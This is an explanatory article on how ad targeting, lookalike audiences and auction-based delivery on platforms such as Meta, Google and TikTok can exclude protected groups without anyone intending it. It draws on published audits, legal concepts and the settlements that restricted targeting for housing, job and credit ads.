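# Unintended algorithmic discrimination in online advertising and platforms: how it arises and how it is detected

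## What is unintended discrimination, and how does a platform decide who sees an ad?

Unintended algorithmic discrimination occurs when an automated system disadvantages a protected group, although nobody who built or used the system chose that result. A protected group is a set of people who share a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination, such as sex, race or age. In online advertising, the harm is usually that some people never see an ad for a job, flat, loan or college course because the platform showed it to others. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a study of an ad campaign for small-business owners, reports that auditors have repeatedly found ads for jobs, housing and education reaching protected groups unequally.

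*Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) describes ads for lumber industry jobs that the researchers bought on Facebook and aimed at both adult men and women. In the most extreme case, 90% of the people who saw the ad were men. An ad for supermarket cashiers, aimed at the same audience, reached 85% women. The researchers hadn't asked for either result, and nobody at Facebook had to intend it, because the system could produce it just by working as usual.

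### The path of an ad

The path has two parts, ad creation and ad delivery. During creation, the advertiser makes the choices. For the lumber ad, the advertiser first chose a headline, a text, an image and a link, and then chose which users could be shown the ad, a step called targeting. An advertiser can target by age, place or interests, upload a list of known people, or ask for a lookalike audience of users who resemble the people on such a list. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the criteria and is active on the platform.

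The advertiser also sets a budget and an objective, meaning the result the platform should try to get. Ali and colleagues chose clicks on the link. According to Meta's *Bidding overview*, the company's current guide for developers, Facebook uses the objective to decide who gets the ad. If an advertiser picks app installs, Facebook shows the ad to people who are more likely to install the app.

Advertisers can hand much of this work to the platform. Meta's Advantage+ tools automatically choose audiences, divide budgets and adjust bids, according to a 2024 Meta engineering post. When an advertiser uses these tools, it becomes hard to tell which choices were the advertiser's and which were the platform's.

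Ad delivery is the platform's choice of which eligible users see an ad. The platform makes this choice again each time a user scrolls towards an empty ad slot. A retrieval system called Andromeda first cuts tens of millions of candidate ads to a few thousand, using predictions of what that user will find interesting. Larger models then rank those ads, and the ones that remain compete in an auction. An ad cut during retrieval never reaches the auction, where the platform compares bids.

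Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the auction rule in this form:

> total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The ad with the highest total value wins the slot. The advertiser bid reflects how much the desired result, such as a click, is worth to the advertiser. The estimated action rate is the platform's prediction of how likely this user is to produce that result. The ad quality score estimates how good the ad's content is, including its text and image.

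The platform usually sets the advertiser bid, despite its name. Most advertisers on Meta state a budget and may cap what they will pay per result, and Meta's software then bids for each user on their behalf. Imana and colleagues stress that Meta's machine learning controls all three terms and that the advertiser sees none of them. The advertiser directly controls only the content, the targeting, the objective, the budget and any cap.

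Facebook has described these terms differently at different times. In the documentation that Ali and colleagues read in 2019, the estimated action rate meant how well an ad performed with users in general, while "quality and relevance" meant how interesting a given user would find it. Under both descriptions, the total value includes a prediction about the individual user, which is the part that matters for discrimination.

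In *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Meta engineers Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023) write the rule as what one showing of the ad is worth to the advertiser plus a quality bid. This is the same rule with the multiplication already done. For example, if a click is worth $5 and a user has a 2% chance of clicking, one showing is worth 10 cents.

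Suppose, as an invented example, that a click on the lumber ad is worth $5, the quality score adds 1 cent, and the strongest rival ad has a total value of 8 cents for every user. For a man with a predicted 2% chance of clicking, the lumber ad's total value is 11 cents, so it wins. For a woman with a predicted 1% chance, its total value is 6 cents, so it loses. She never sees the ad, even though her predicted chance of clicking is half his, not zero. Real rivals change from one auction to the next, so a group with lower predictions would normally see the ad less often rather than never.

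Platforms also adjust delivery in ways the rule doesn't cover. They sometimes pass over an advertiser who has just won an auction for the same user, and they try to spread a budget evenly over the campaign. Ali and colleagues note that the platforms document these adjustments poorly.

After an ad runs, the platform records how users responded and uses those records in later predictions. Meta (2026) describes GEM, the central prediction model behind ads on Facebook and Instagram. Meta trains GEM on the content of ads and on records of how users engage with them, with inputs that include a user's activity history and location. Its tasks include predicting clicks and conversions (sales or sign-ups that follow a click). If the lumber ad's early viewers are mostly men, most of its recorded clicks will probably come from men too, and the next round of predictions will build on that record.

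### Skew and discrimination

Skew measures the difference between a group's share of an ad's audience and its share of a stated baseline, so it depends heavily on the baseline chosen. Suppose the lumber ad's audience is 90% male. If the baseline is the eligible audience and half of those people are men, the skew is 40 percentage points. It would be only 10 points if the baseline were the existing workforce of a trade that is 80% male.

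The unit of measurement also matters. Ali and colleagues count reach, the number of different people who saw the ad, while Meta's engineers count impressions, the number of times it was shown. If 100 women see an ad once each and 100 men see it three times each, men account for half of the reach but three quarters of the impressions.

US lawyers use two concepts to judge whether a skew is unlawful. Disparate treatment means treating people worse because they belong to a protected group, as when an employer excludes women from a job ad's target audience. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The nearest European terms are direct and indirect discrimination. Under Article 2 of the EU's 2006 directive on sex equality in employment, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably on grounds of sex than another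 person is, or would be, treated in a comparable situation. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral criterion or practice would put one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless a legitimate aim justifies it and the means are "appropriate and necessary".

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, explains that intention is irrelevant in the law on indirect discrimination because the law looks at a practice's effects. But an effect alone does not settle a case. In *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015), Solon Barocas, who studies the social effects of data analysis, and the lawyer Andrew Selbst describe the American procedure for the federal employment regulator. The complainant first shows a disproportionate effect, which is the most that a skew in who sees an ad can establish.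 The employer may then defend the practice as a business necessity, and the complainant may answer that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

Suppose an employer advertises for lorry drivers who already hold the licence, in an invented region where 750 men and 250 women hold one. The platform shows the ad to 40% of the licensed men, 40% of the licensed women and nobody else. The audience is 300 men and 100 women, so it is 75% male, 25 points above an eligible audience that is half male. Yet licensed women had the same chance of seeing the ad as licensed men. If the platform showed the same 400 people an ad for a warehouse job that needs no licence, the skew would still be 25 points, but many women who could have done the job would have missed the ad. The skew alone doesn't distinguish the two cases, yet the complaint about the warehouse ad is much stronger, though a court would still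 have to hear any justification.

Timmaraju and colleagues draw the same distinction in technical terms. In computer science, equal opportunity requires equal chances among people who qualify, while demographic parity compares whole groups regardless of qualification. They write that Meta's comparison of the people who see an ad with its eligible audience could count as either, depending on whether one regards the advertiser's targeting as a test of who qualifies. They say only that a sizeable gap between the two audiences "might indicate" unintentional unfairness in the ranking of ads.

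### Where the disadvantage enters

*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), by Barocas and Selbst, is the standard account of how algorithms come to discriminate without anyone intending it. They argue that algorithmic discrimination is almost always an unintended result of an algorithm's use and rarely a conscious choice by its programmers. They identify five ways it can enter: how people define the goal, which data they collect, how they label the data, which features they select, and proxies. Barocas and Selbst were writing about employers who mine personnel records to find good staff, but each of the five has a counterpart in how an ad reaches its viewers.

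The advertiser defines the goal by choosing an objective. An employer wants capable people who will stay, but a platform can't observe that, so the employer settles for something the platform can count. Meta's documentation lists link clicks, leads and conversions among the options. Each substitute can affect groups differently. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a company that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background tend to live further from work and depend on worse transport, this definition counts against them even when they outperform their colleagues in other respects. Similarly, a goal of clicks favours the people who click most, who may not be those who would apply or do the job well.

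The data come from the record of past responses and from any list the advertiser uploads. Boston used a smartphone app called Street Bump to collect reports of road damage from volunteers as they drove. Poorer districts with fewer smartphones would send in fewer reports and get fewer repairs, a bias the city tried to correct. An advertising record has a similar gap because it contains responses only from people who saw the ads. For example, a woman who never received a forestry ad adds no evidence about whether women click on forestry ads.

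The classic example of biased labelling is a British medical school that in the 1980s built a program from its earlier admission files to sort applications. The staff who made those earlier decisions had been biased against women and people with an immigrant background, and the program reproduced their choices. In an ad system, users label the data by clicking or scrolling past, and the platform stores each response as a success or a failure. These responses can also reflect the effects of discrimination. A woman who expects employers in a male-dominated trade to reject her may scroll past an ad for a job she could do, and the platform will record a lack of interest.

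Features are the details that a model has about each person. Barocas and Selbst observe that employers rely on the reputation of an applicant's university because the information is free, although it is a poor indicator of skill. Members of some protected groups attend famous universities at lower rates, so these employers disproportionately overlook able people from those groups. An ad model uses whatever data the platform has, such as activity history and location. A forestry certificate would appear in that data only indirectly, if at all. Without the detail that distinguishes an unusual candidate, the model can only predict from what other people with similar records did.

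A proxy is a feature that does not name a protected group but is statistically linked to it, such as a postcode in a city where people of different races live in different districts. Proxies can affect who sees an ad both when an advertiser targets by place and when the model uses location to estimate the action rate. Deleting sex and race from the data leaves other details that carry much of the same information. Barocas and Selbst describe Evolv, a company that predicted which employees would soon quit. It found that the distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors, but stopped using it because distance could also track race.

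Another difficulty with proxies is that they can cause harm even when a model predicts accurately. The other four problems often make a model less accurate, and better data or a better goal might help. Barocas and Selbst concede that there is no obvious point at which a feature becomes too strongly linked to a protected group, or relevant enough to justify its use.

Someone who wants to discriminate can use any of these routes on purpose, for instance by picking a postcode because of who lives there. Barocas and Selbst were less worried about this than about unintended discrimination. They argued that employment discrimination is already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer would gain little from hiding it this way. That argument is weaker for advertising, where platforms have supplied the tools for excluding people. In 2016, ProPublica journalists were able to run housing ads on Facebook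 that excluded users by "ethnic affinity". Barocas and Selbst's other reason, that unintended discrimination is probably far more common and easier to overlook, holds up better.

Advertisers have to outbid each other to reach users, but the list does not cover this auction because an employer sorting applications has no one to outbid. Ali and colleagues point out that advertisers value some users more than others, so an ad with a small budget is more likely to lose the auctions for those users. If most of them are women, the ad's audience will skew towards men even when the platform predicts the same action rate for both.

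## How can neutral targeting criteria exclude a protected group?

ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, tested Facebook's "ethnic affinity" setting in October 2016. Its reporters bought an ad aimed at people looking for a home and excluded anyone with an affinity for African-American, Asian-American or Hispanic people. Facebook approved the ad in 15 minutes, according to ProPublica's *Facebook lets advertisers exclude users by race*. The ad ran in Facebook's housing categories but did not offer a home.

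Facebook replied that ethnic affinity was not race. It did not ask users their race, but inferred their affinity from the pages and posts they had liked or engaged with. Affinity was therefore a proxy for race, though its name made the connection unusually obvious. In November 2016 Facebook promised to stop advertisers from using it in ads for housing, jobs and credit (*Facebook tweaks race-based ad targeting policy*, 2016). A year later ProPublica bought dozens of ads for fictional rental homes, excluding groups such as African Americans, Spanish speakers, mothers of high-school children and people interested in wheelchair ramps. Facebook approved every ad, nearly all within three minutes, and later blamed a technical failure.

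Civil rights groups, a trade union and individual users brought five legal actions against Facebook between 2016 and 2018, and Facebook settled them together in March 2019. The ACLU's *Summary of Settlements Between Civil Rights Advocates and Facebook* (2019) sets out the new rules for housing, job and credit ads. Advertisers lost the choice of age, gender and postcode, and had to create these ads in a separate portal with fewer options. (The American Civil Liberties Union, or ACLU, represented some of the people who had complained.)

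The ACLU's *Exhibit A Programmatic Relief* says the settlement required Facebook to remove interests and other traits whose names described a protected group or appeared to be associated with one. An interest in mountain biking would remain available even if most mountain bikers belonged to one group. Advertisers could also still upload lists of their customers. The settlement therefore removed labels that an advertiser might use knowingly, but left many criteria that correlate with membership in a protected group without naming it.

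### Measuring the effect of a criterion

A year before the settlement, Speicher, Ali and colleagues (2018), in *Potential for Discrimination in Online Targeted Advertising*, had argued that the way to judge targeting is to look at who ends up in the audience. They proposed a measure called the representation ratio:

> representation ratio = share of the group that the criteria select ÷ share of everyone else that the criteria select

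A ratio of 1 means the criteria select group members and other people at the same rate. Speicher and colleagues suggested treating anything below 0.8 or above 1.25 as a warning. They borrowed these values from the four-fifths benchmark in US employment law, under which regulators look more closely at an employer who selects one group at less than 80% of the highest group's rate.

Suppose an employer shows a job ad only to people with a particular interest, which 18% of women and 30% of men on a platform have. The ratio for women is then 0.18 ÷ 0.30 = 0.6, well below the benchmark. If the baseline is half female, the ad's audience is 37.5% female, a skew of 12.5 percentage points below the baseline.

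Like skew, the ratio depends on the baseline. Speicher and colleagues define it over the people who would find the ad relevant, such as licensed drivers for a lorry-driving job. Outside researchers usually can't identify those people, so Speicher and colleagues assumed in their measurements that the relevant people had the same make-up as the general population. A low ratio is therefore a reason to check whether the criterion is relevant to the job or flat.

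### Interests

Platforms infer interests from what people do online. In 2018 Facebook kept a standard list of more than 1,100 attributes for each US user, along with hundreds of thousands of narrower interests in particular publications, foods or hobbies.

To find out which attributes correlated with race, Speicher and colleagues used people whose race they knew from public voter records. They downloaded 7.5 million records from North Carolina, where the files include each voter's race, sex and age. They drew 10,000 voters at random from each group and uploaded the names and contact details to Facebook as if they were customer lists. Without running any ads, they then added one attribute at a time and noted how many people on each list Facebook estimated an ad could reach.

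Some ordinary interests differed sharply by race. Black voters were about a third as likely as others to have an interest in mountain biking (a ratio of 0.35) and nearly five times as likely to have one in online games (4.91). White voters were more than twice as likely as others to have an interest in hiking (2.27) and a fifth as likely to have one in online games (0.20). Asian voters were about half as likely as others to have an interest in country music (0.48). Political labels differed even more. Black voters were less than a fifth as likely as others to have the label "very conservative" (0.18). Facebook's label "very liberal" had a ratio of 6.44 for black voters, close to the 7.06 for "African American affinity", the option that had caused the scandal.

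An outdoor shop that wants sales staff who know its products might reasonably target a job ad at people interested in mountain biking. The ad would then miss most of the black users it could have reached. Nothing in the process would alert the shop, because the ad tool estimated how many people the ad could reach without breaking that number down by race.

Narrower interests could be more skewed. Women made up 90% of the users interested in the magazine *Marie Claire*, against 54% of US Facebook users, a representation ratio of about 7.7. Once an advertiser had picked an interest, Facebook suggested others, and their audiences tended to come from the same part of the population. About 80% of the people interested in the conservative site Townhall.com were "very conservative", compared with 14% of US users, and each of the four interests Facebook suggested alongside it had an audience that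 was at least 59% very conservative. An advertiser who accepts such suggestions may add many people to an audience without making it much more varied.

These are extreme cases, because Speicher and colleagues searched for criteria that a malicious advertiser could exploit. *On the Potential for Discrimination via Composition* (Venkatadri and Mislove, 2020) is a better guide to the ordinary range, because it covers all 393 standard attributes left in the restricted portal that Facebook built after the settlement. For men, the middle 80% of attributes had ratios between 0.5 and 1.84. So even after Facebook had removed the options with names that suggested a protected group, one attribute in ten selected men at half the rate of women or less, and another one in ten selected them at nearly double the rate or more.

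### Location and language

Postcodes are the most familiar proxy for race. In its 2017 test, ProPublica aimed a housing ad at the Brooklyn postcodes where more than half of residents were non-Hispanic white people, and Facebook approved it. ProPublica chose the postcodes for their racial makeup, but a letting agent who chose them because they were close to the office would have targeted the same audience.

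The 2019 settlement replaced postcodes with a circle that has a radius of at least 15 miles around a city centre or address. A circle that size takes in many neighbourhoods, so it is much harder to draw around one group. It can still exclude people, though. If an employer centres it on an outer suburb, for example, it may not reach districts on the far side of the city. The parties agreed that they could change the radius for housing ads if the facts showed that 15 miles did little to address segregation.

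Targeting by language can also exclude a protected group, which is easier to overlook because it seems sensible to show an English ad to people who read English. In 2016 a Facebook manager defended the exclusion tools to ProPublica on similar grounds, saying that an advertiser might run an English campaign without the Hispanic affinity group and compare it with one in Spanish. Suppose that 25% of Hispanic users and 1% of other users have their accounts set to Spanish. A landlord who selects only English accounts then reaches 75% of Hispanic users and 99% of other users, a ratio of 0.76. Many of the people left out may read English well. The setting is easier to defend for a job that requires fluent English, although an account's language is weak evidence of fluency.

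### Customer lists and website visitors

When an advertiser uploads a customer list, the platform matches the names, phone numbers or email addresses to accounts. The file need not mention race or sex, so a platform that checks only the names of targeting criteria will not flag it. But the list reflects whom the business has served. If a mortgage lender's past borrowers are mostly white, the ads it targets to that list will go mostly to white people.

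When Facebook matched the voter lists to its users, the resulting audiences largely kept the make-up of the lists for women and black voters. From a list of 10,000 women, Facebook could reach about 7,000 people, 91% of them women according to its own records. From a list of 10,000 black voters, it could reach 6,300 people, 83% of whom had African American affinity. This check against Facebook's records worked less well for Asian voters, where only 29% had the corresponding affinity. Speicher and colleagues suspected this was because users do not usually give Facebook their race.

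Matching can also introduce a gap that the list did not have. Facebook could reach 7,100 of the 10,000 voters aged 18 to 34 but only 5,700 of the 10,000 aged 55 and over. At those rates, a list with equal numbers from both age groups would reach older people at about 0.8 times the rate of younger people, which is right at the benchmark. Some of the older voters may have had no account and others may not have used Facebook daily, but the experiment doesn't separate the two. If the advertiser then builds a lookalike audience from the list, the imbalance can spread to millions of people who were never customers.

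Advertisers can also target a list of people who have visited their website. The platform compiles this list using a small piece of its code, known as a pixel, that the advertiser adds to the site. Facebook's restricted portal still allowed this targeting in 2020. Neither Speicher and colleagues nor Venkatadri and Mislove measured who ends up in such audiences, but the ratio is calculated in the same way as for other lists. If 80 of every 1,000 men in a region and 20 of every 1,000 women have visited a tool supplier's site, and the supplier advertises a vacancy only to visitors, the ratio for women is 0.25. The supplier's earlier ads also affect this ratio, because people who saw them were more likely to visit.

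### Combining criteria

Most advertisers set several criteria at once. Suppose the employer in the first example also requires a second interest, which 18% of women and 30% of men have, and that the two interests are independent within each sex, so people with one are as likely as anyone else of that sex to have the other. The employer now selects 18% of 18% of the women, or 3.24%, and 30% of 30% of the men, or 9%. The ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's falls from 0.6 to 0.36, which is 0.6 × 0.6.

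Because the ratios multiply, criteria that each pass the benchmark can fail it in combination. If a location, a language setting and an interest have ratios of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.85 for some group, and all three are independent, the combined ratio is 0.69. This happens only when a user must meet every criterion. If the employer accepts people with either of the two interests, it selects about 33% of women and 51% of men, and the ratio rises slightly, to 0.64.

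Real interests are often not independent. In Facebook's restricted portal, Venkatadri and Mislove found a ratio for men of 3.71 for an interest in electrical engineering and 2.18 for an interest in cars. If the two interests were independent, requiring both would give a ratio of 8.1, but they measured 12.43. Men and women interested in electrical engineering differed more in their interest in cars than men and women in the whole population did.

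Venkatadri and Mislove found that pair by deliberately combining the most skewed attributes. Among the pairs most skewed towards men, one in ten had a ratio of 8.98 or more, and for sets of three that threshold rose to 19.77. Pairs chosen at random are closer to what a well-meaning advertiser might pick. The extra skew in these was modest, but they still tended to be more skewed than single attributes, for instance against users aged 18 to 24.

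Removing the most skewed attributes can still leave combinations that produce skewed audiences. Venkatadri and Mislove simulated removing the 10% of attributes most skewed towards men, then searched for the most skewed pairs among the rest. One in ten of those pairs still had a ratio above 3, and the highest was 5.23. They concluded that a platform should measure the audience produced by an advertiser's full set of criteria, and review advertisers who repeatedly choose skewed audiences.

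Such narrow audiences can easily be large enough for an entire ad campaign. The typical pair skewed towards women in the restricted portal reached only about 0.5% of the women on Facebook, but that is 570,000 people, and most advertisers pay for only tens of thousands of impressions.

The restricted portal also makes it harder to check whether targeting criteria exclude a protected group. Venkatadri and Mislove calculated the ratios by adding a gender or age filter to an audience and seeing how its estimated size changed. The portal has no such filters, so they had to rebuild each audience in Facebook's ordinary ad tool. An employer checking whether its criteria left out women would have to do the same.

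### The limits now in force

The 2019 settlement's three-year term ended in 2022, and court oversight of Meta under a later settlement with the Justice Department was due to end in June 2026, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Meta reaches settlement regarding housing ads*. Meta has kept the restrictions in its current advertising policy, *Discriminatory Practices*, and gives the details in *Special Ad Categories*, which it updated in May 2026. Google introduced narrower limits in October 2020 and explains them in *Housing in personalized advertising* and *FAQs related to the update to the Personalized advertising policy*. TikTok sets out its rules in *List of targeting restrictions for Special Ad Categories*, from November 2025, and *Housing, Employment, and Credit ("HEC") Ad Policy*.

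| Platform | Where the limits apply | Criteria that advertisers cannot use | Location | Lists and lookalike audiences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Advertisers based in the US; ads reaching the US, Canada or parts of Europe | Age, gender, behaviour, demographics, interests outside an approved list, any exclusion by interest | No postcodes or neighbourhoods; radius of at least 15 miles or 25 km (15 km in Europe) | No lookalike audiences; some customer lists ineligible |
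| Google | US and Canada | Age, gender, parental status, marital status | No ZIP codes; radius of at least 1 km | Customer and visitor lists allowed unless the advertiser built them with a barred criterion |
| TikTok | Advertisers based in the US; ads reaching the US or Canada | Age (beyond a minimum of 18), gender, parental status, marital status, price of the user's device | No ZIP codes | No lookalike audiences |

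All three platforms apply these limits to housing, jobs and credit. In January 2025 Meta widened the credit category in the US to include all financial products and services. Meta extended its rules to Canada in December 2020 and to Europe a year later, though advertisers offering credit in Europe may still choose an age range. Advertisers based outside the US can opt out if their ads reach none of these places.

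In practice, Google and Meta differ most in location targeting. A circle with Google's minimum radius covers about 3 square kilometres, while one with Meta's North American minimum covers nearly 2,000. Google bars targeting by ZIP code, but a landlord can still draw a circle around a single neighbourhood. Google also allows these ads to be targeted by household income and homeownership, both of which differ by race in the United States.

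TikTok comes closest to what the researchers recommended. It bars options that appear to relate to a protected group, and says these may include keywords highly correlated with one. Meta's approved list of interests could exclude the same proxies, but the list grew out of a settlement under which options were judged by their names. Meta's published restrictions do not mention language.

Skewed targeting matters particularly on LinkedIn because people use it to find work. In 2020, gender and age range were among the attributes its advertisers could use to select users. Of the LinkedIn attributes that Venkatadri and Mislove measured, one in ten selected men at more than twice the rate of women, a stronger skew towards men than on Facebook. These figures are six years old, and LinkedIn's rules may have changed since.

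Ads for college courses fall outside all of these categories, so a university can generally still choose the age and gender of its audience. In October 2026, Meta began letting advertisers match each image or video in an ordinary ad campaign to an age range and gender (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's per-creative audiences force ad sets to stay open to all genders*). One of Meta's examples was a financial firm that decides its retirement-planning videos best suit people aged 50 to 65. Meta did not say which countries the feature covers, and in the United States, Meta's rules for financial products would normally prevent a firm from choosing that age range.

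## Why do audiences built by similarity copy the make-up of the source list?

Employers advertising jobs on Facebook could once upload a list of current staff or past applicants, called the source list, instead of describing whom they wanted to reach. Facebook then built a lookalike audience of users who resembled the people on the list. In 2018 a trade union, the Communications Workers of America, sued T-Mobile, Amazon and many other large employers over their use of Facebook ads. Zang's *How Facebook's Advertising Algorithms Can Discriminate By Race and Ethnicity* reports the union's allegation that the employers had used lookalike audiences to find candidates demographically similar to their existing workforce, at the expense of older workers. Facebook no longer allows lookalike audiences for job ads, but it still offers them for most other ads.

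### How a platform builds a lookalike audience

The platform first matches the source list to user accounts. Meta's developer guide, *Lookalike Audiences*, sets a minimum of 100 people. Instead of uploading a list, the advertiser can start from visitors to its website, fans of its Facebook page or people who responded to its earlier ads.

Next, the platform looks for what those people have in common. Meta does not publish the full set of traits it uses. *Reframing Audience Expansion through the Lens of Probability Density Estimation* (2023) describes two common methods. One scores each user by their average similarity to everyone on the list. The other trains a model to distinguish people on the list from people who are not, then scores each user by how much they resemble the people on it.

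Finally, the platform ranks the users in a country by score and keeps those at the top. On Meta, the advertiser can keep anywhere from the top 1% to the top 20%. TikTok's *About lookalike audiences* lists narrow, balanced and broad versions. A smaller audience resembles the source list more closely.

This procedure can't separate the traits that made people good at a job from traits they merely share. Suppose a warehouse firm has always recruited through a local football club, so most of its staff are young men who follow football. The platform will find that an interest in football distinguishes the staff from other users, and it will show the next vacancy to football fans. The firm hires from the applicants and uploads its updated staff list the following year. Liking football has become a condition for hearing about the job, although nobody decided that it should be.

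### How sex affects the audience when nobody uses it

Suppose a platform has 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 40% of the men and 10% of the women like a certain page. An employer whose staff are 90% male uploads its staff list. The page has nothing to do with the work, and men and women on the staff like it at the same rates as other men and women. But 37% of the staff like it, compared with 25% of all users, because most of the staff are men.

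The page therefore looks like something the staff have in common. If the platform selects everyone who likes it, the audience contains 400 men and 100 women, so it is 80% male. The platform never used sex to choose the audience, so deleting sex from its data would not change this result.

Few signals are as strong as that page, but a platform can combine thousands of weak ones. Suppose 30% of men and 20% of women like each of 20 other pages. The fans of any one page are only 60% male. Now suppose the platform selects users who like at least 11 of the 20. If the likes are independent within each sex, about 1.7% of men and 0.06% of women qualify. Together they are roughly the top 1% of users, and 97% of them are men. Real signals overlap, so each would add less than in this example, but a platform has far more than 20 of them.

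Computer scientists call deleting protected attributes "fairness through unawareness". It fails when the same information is spread across the remaining data, because a model will combine the pieces whenever doing so improves its predictions. Deleting obvious proxies as well, such as postcodes, removes only some of this information. In 2019 the US housing department proposed a rule that would have let a company defeat a disparate impact claim by showing that its model was predictive and did not rely on close proxies for a protected group. None of the 20 pages is a close proxy for sex, so a model that used them might have qualified for this defence.

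### Facebook's version without protected attributes

Facebook tried this approach on a large scale after a March 2019 settlement with civil rights groups required it to change its lookalike tool for housing, job and credit ads. The new version, Special Ad Audiences, ignored age, gender, relationship status, religious and political views, school, ZIP code and a profile field labelled "interested in". The settlement still let the tool consider a user's profession and field of study, which often differ between men and women. Facebook said the tool relied on similarities in online behaviour.

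Facebook kept the ordinary Lookalike tool for other ads, so outsiders could give it and the Special Ad tool the same source list and compare the results. Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues did this between October and December 2019 for *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2019). To test sex, they made seven lists of 10,000 New York voters, ranging from no men to all men. To test age, they made six lists, each from a single age group. They turned every list into a Lookalike audience and a Special Ad audience, each containing 1% of US users, or about 2.3 million people. They then showed both audiences the same bland ad for Google's search engine and read the viewers' age and sex from Facebook's reports.

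Facebook does not report viewers' race or politics, so the researchers studied these using its estimates of audience size instead of running ads. From North Carolina's voter files, which record race and party, they drew a source list of 10,000 black voters and a separate reference list of 900,000 black voters, and did the same for white voters, Democrats and Republicans. They could then estimate how much of each reference list an audience contained. In one example, Facebook estimated that it could reach 397,000 people a day in a Lookalike audience, but only 360,000 when the researchers excluded the reference list of white voters. The audience therefore included 37,000 people from that list, or 46% of the 81,000 people on it whom Facebook could reach.

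| Everyone on the source list | What the researchers measured | Lookalike audience | Special Ad audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Women among viewers | 96.1% | 91.2% |
| Men | Men among viewers | Over 99% | Over 95% |
| Aged 18–24 | Viewers aged 18–24 | 88.7% | 88.3% |
| Aged 65 and over | Viewers aged 65 and over | 66.4% | 48.5% |
| Black voters | Share of black and white reference lists included | 61.0% and 16.0% | 62.3% and 12.3% |
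| White voters | Share of black and white reference lists included | 16.9% and 42.0% | 10.4% and 35.8% |
| Democrats | Share of Democratic and Republican reference lists included | 51.6% and 31.8% | 42.2% and 25.8% |
| Republicans | Share of Democratic and Republican reference lists included | 28.1% and 50.0% | 25.0% and 47.0% |

Ignoring the protected attributes made little difference to the audiences' skew by sex. It reduced the skew by age more, at least for lists of older people. The average viewer of the ad based on voters aged 65 and over was 57.7 years old with the Special Ad audience and 63.5 with the Lookalike one. It did not reduce the skew by race. When the researchers repeated the test with other random lists, the Special Ad audiences based on white voters were as skewed as the Lookalike ones, and those based on black voters were slightly more skewed.

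Sapiezynski and colleagues judged the political skew to be somewhat smaller in the Special Ad audiences. For the list of Democrats, the gap between the two parties' percentages shrank from 19.8 points to 16.4, but for the list of Republicans it stayed at about 22 points. Even the change for Democrats may mean little, because the Special Ad audience based on them included fewer voters of both parties and still included Democrats at about 1.6 times the rate of Republicans, the same ratio as in the Lookalike audience.

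### What happened with a real workforce

The researchers also simulated an employer, using Facebook's own staff as the source list. They generated 12 million email addresses by putting every combination of two to five letters in front of "@fb.com", and Facebook matched 11,000 of them to accounts. For comparison, they made a second list of 11,000 accounts from random US phone numbers. They built a Special Ad audience from each list and ran the same general job ad to both audiences at the same time, with the same budget.

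In the audience based on Facebook's staff, 88% of the people who saw the ad were men, compared with 54% in the random audience. Men aged 25 to 34 alone made up 48%, compared with 15%. The people who saw the ad in the staff-based audience were much more male than Facebook's workforce, which was 63% men by the company's own count.

Ranking users by similarity could produce this result. If 63% of a firm's staff are men, about 26% of the staff will like each of the 20 pages in the earlier example, compared with 25% of all users. A platform that could detect such small differences, and had no stronger signals to use, would still favour users who like the most pages, and its top 1% would still be 97% male. It is also possible that the 11,000 matched accounts included a higher share of men than the whole workforce. The researchers warn that results from one employer can't show how large the effect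 would be for others.

### How far the evidence goes

The figures for sex and age describe the people who saw an ad, so they also include the effects of ad delivery. When the source list had equal numbers of men and women, the people who saw the ad in the Lookalike version were still about 70% male, which the researchers attribute to delivery or to the market for ads. The absolute percentages are therefore a less reliable description of the audience that Facebook built. Comparisons between the two tools are less affected, since both used the same ad.

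For age, one audience did not match the proportions of its source list. The list was 80% people aged 65 or older and 20% people aged 18 to 24, but the younger group made up 70% of the Lookalike ad's viewers and 65% of the Special Ad version's. Delivery may also help to explain this difference.

Ad delivery does not distort the figures for race, but they cover only voters in North Carolina, while the audiences were national. The race of most people in those audiences is unknown, and Sapiezynski and colleagues call these results suggestive rather than conclusive. Most of their source lists also contained only one group, and they used the smallest audience size, which matches the source list most closely. A mixed list and a larger audience would probably produce a weaker skew.

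Zang tested both tools separately in January 2020 and January 2021, again with North Carolina voters, and also found that they produced audiences skewed towards whichever race dominated the source list. The skew grew when the people on the list had names and ZIP codes typical of their race. With the most typical lists, black voters made up 93% of the voters sampled from the Lookalike audience in 2020 and 94% in 2021. One possible reason is that people in segregated areas share more habits and contacts, which gives the platform more to match on.

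*Advertising for Demographically Fair Outcomes* (2020) reports contrary evidence from lookalike campaigns in Greensboro, North Carolina, based on voter lists limited to particular ages and sexes. The campaigns reached the different groups at indistinguishable rates. Meta similarly warns in its guide that a lookalike audience may not keep attributes of the source list such as gender. The Greensboro evidence is weaker than that from two sets of tests that agree on race, because the campaigns covered a single city and drew too few responses for the survey meant to check them. It is still a reason not to assume that every lookalike audience will copy its source.

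### The end of Special Ad Audiences

In June 2022 the Justice Department alleged that the algorithm behind Special Ad Audiences discriminated by race, sex and other protected characteristics when it chose who could receive housing ads. Meta settled the case and agreed to stop using the tool for housing ads by the end of the year. Cormican (2022), in *Updating Special Ad Audiences for housing, employment, credit advertisers*, announced that Meta would withdraw it for job and credit ads too. From 25 August, advertisers could no longer create these audiences in Meta's main ad tool, and on 12 October Meta began pausing the remaining ads that used them. Cormican described Special Ad Audiences as "an early way to address concerns" in a field that was still developing.

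Sapiezynski and colleagues, in a paper whose final version appeared that same month, had suggested a broader interim remedy. They thought it might be right to remove similarity tools from housing, job and credit ads and also to switch off the predictions that steer delivery. Meta removed the tools but did not switch off the predictions.

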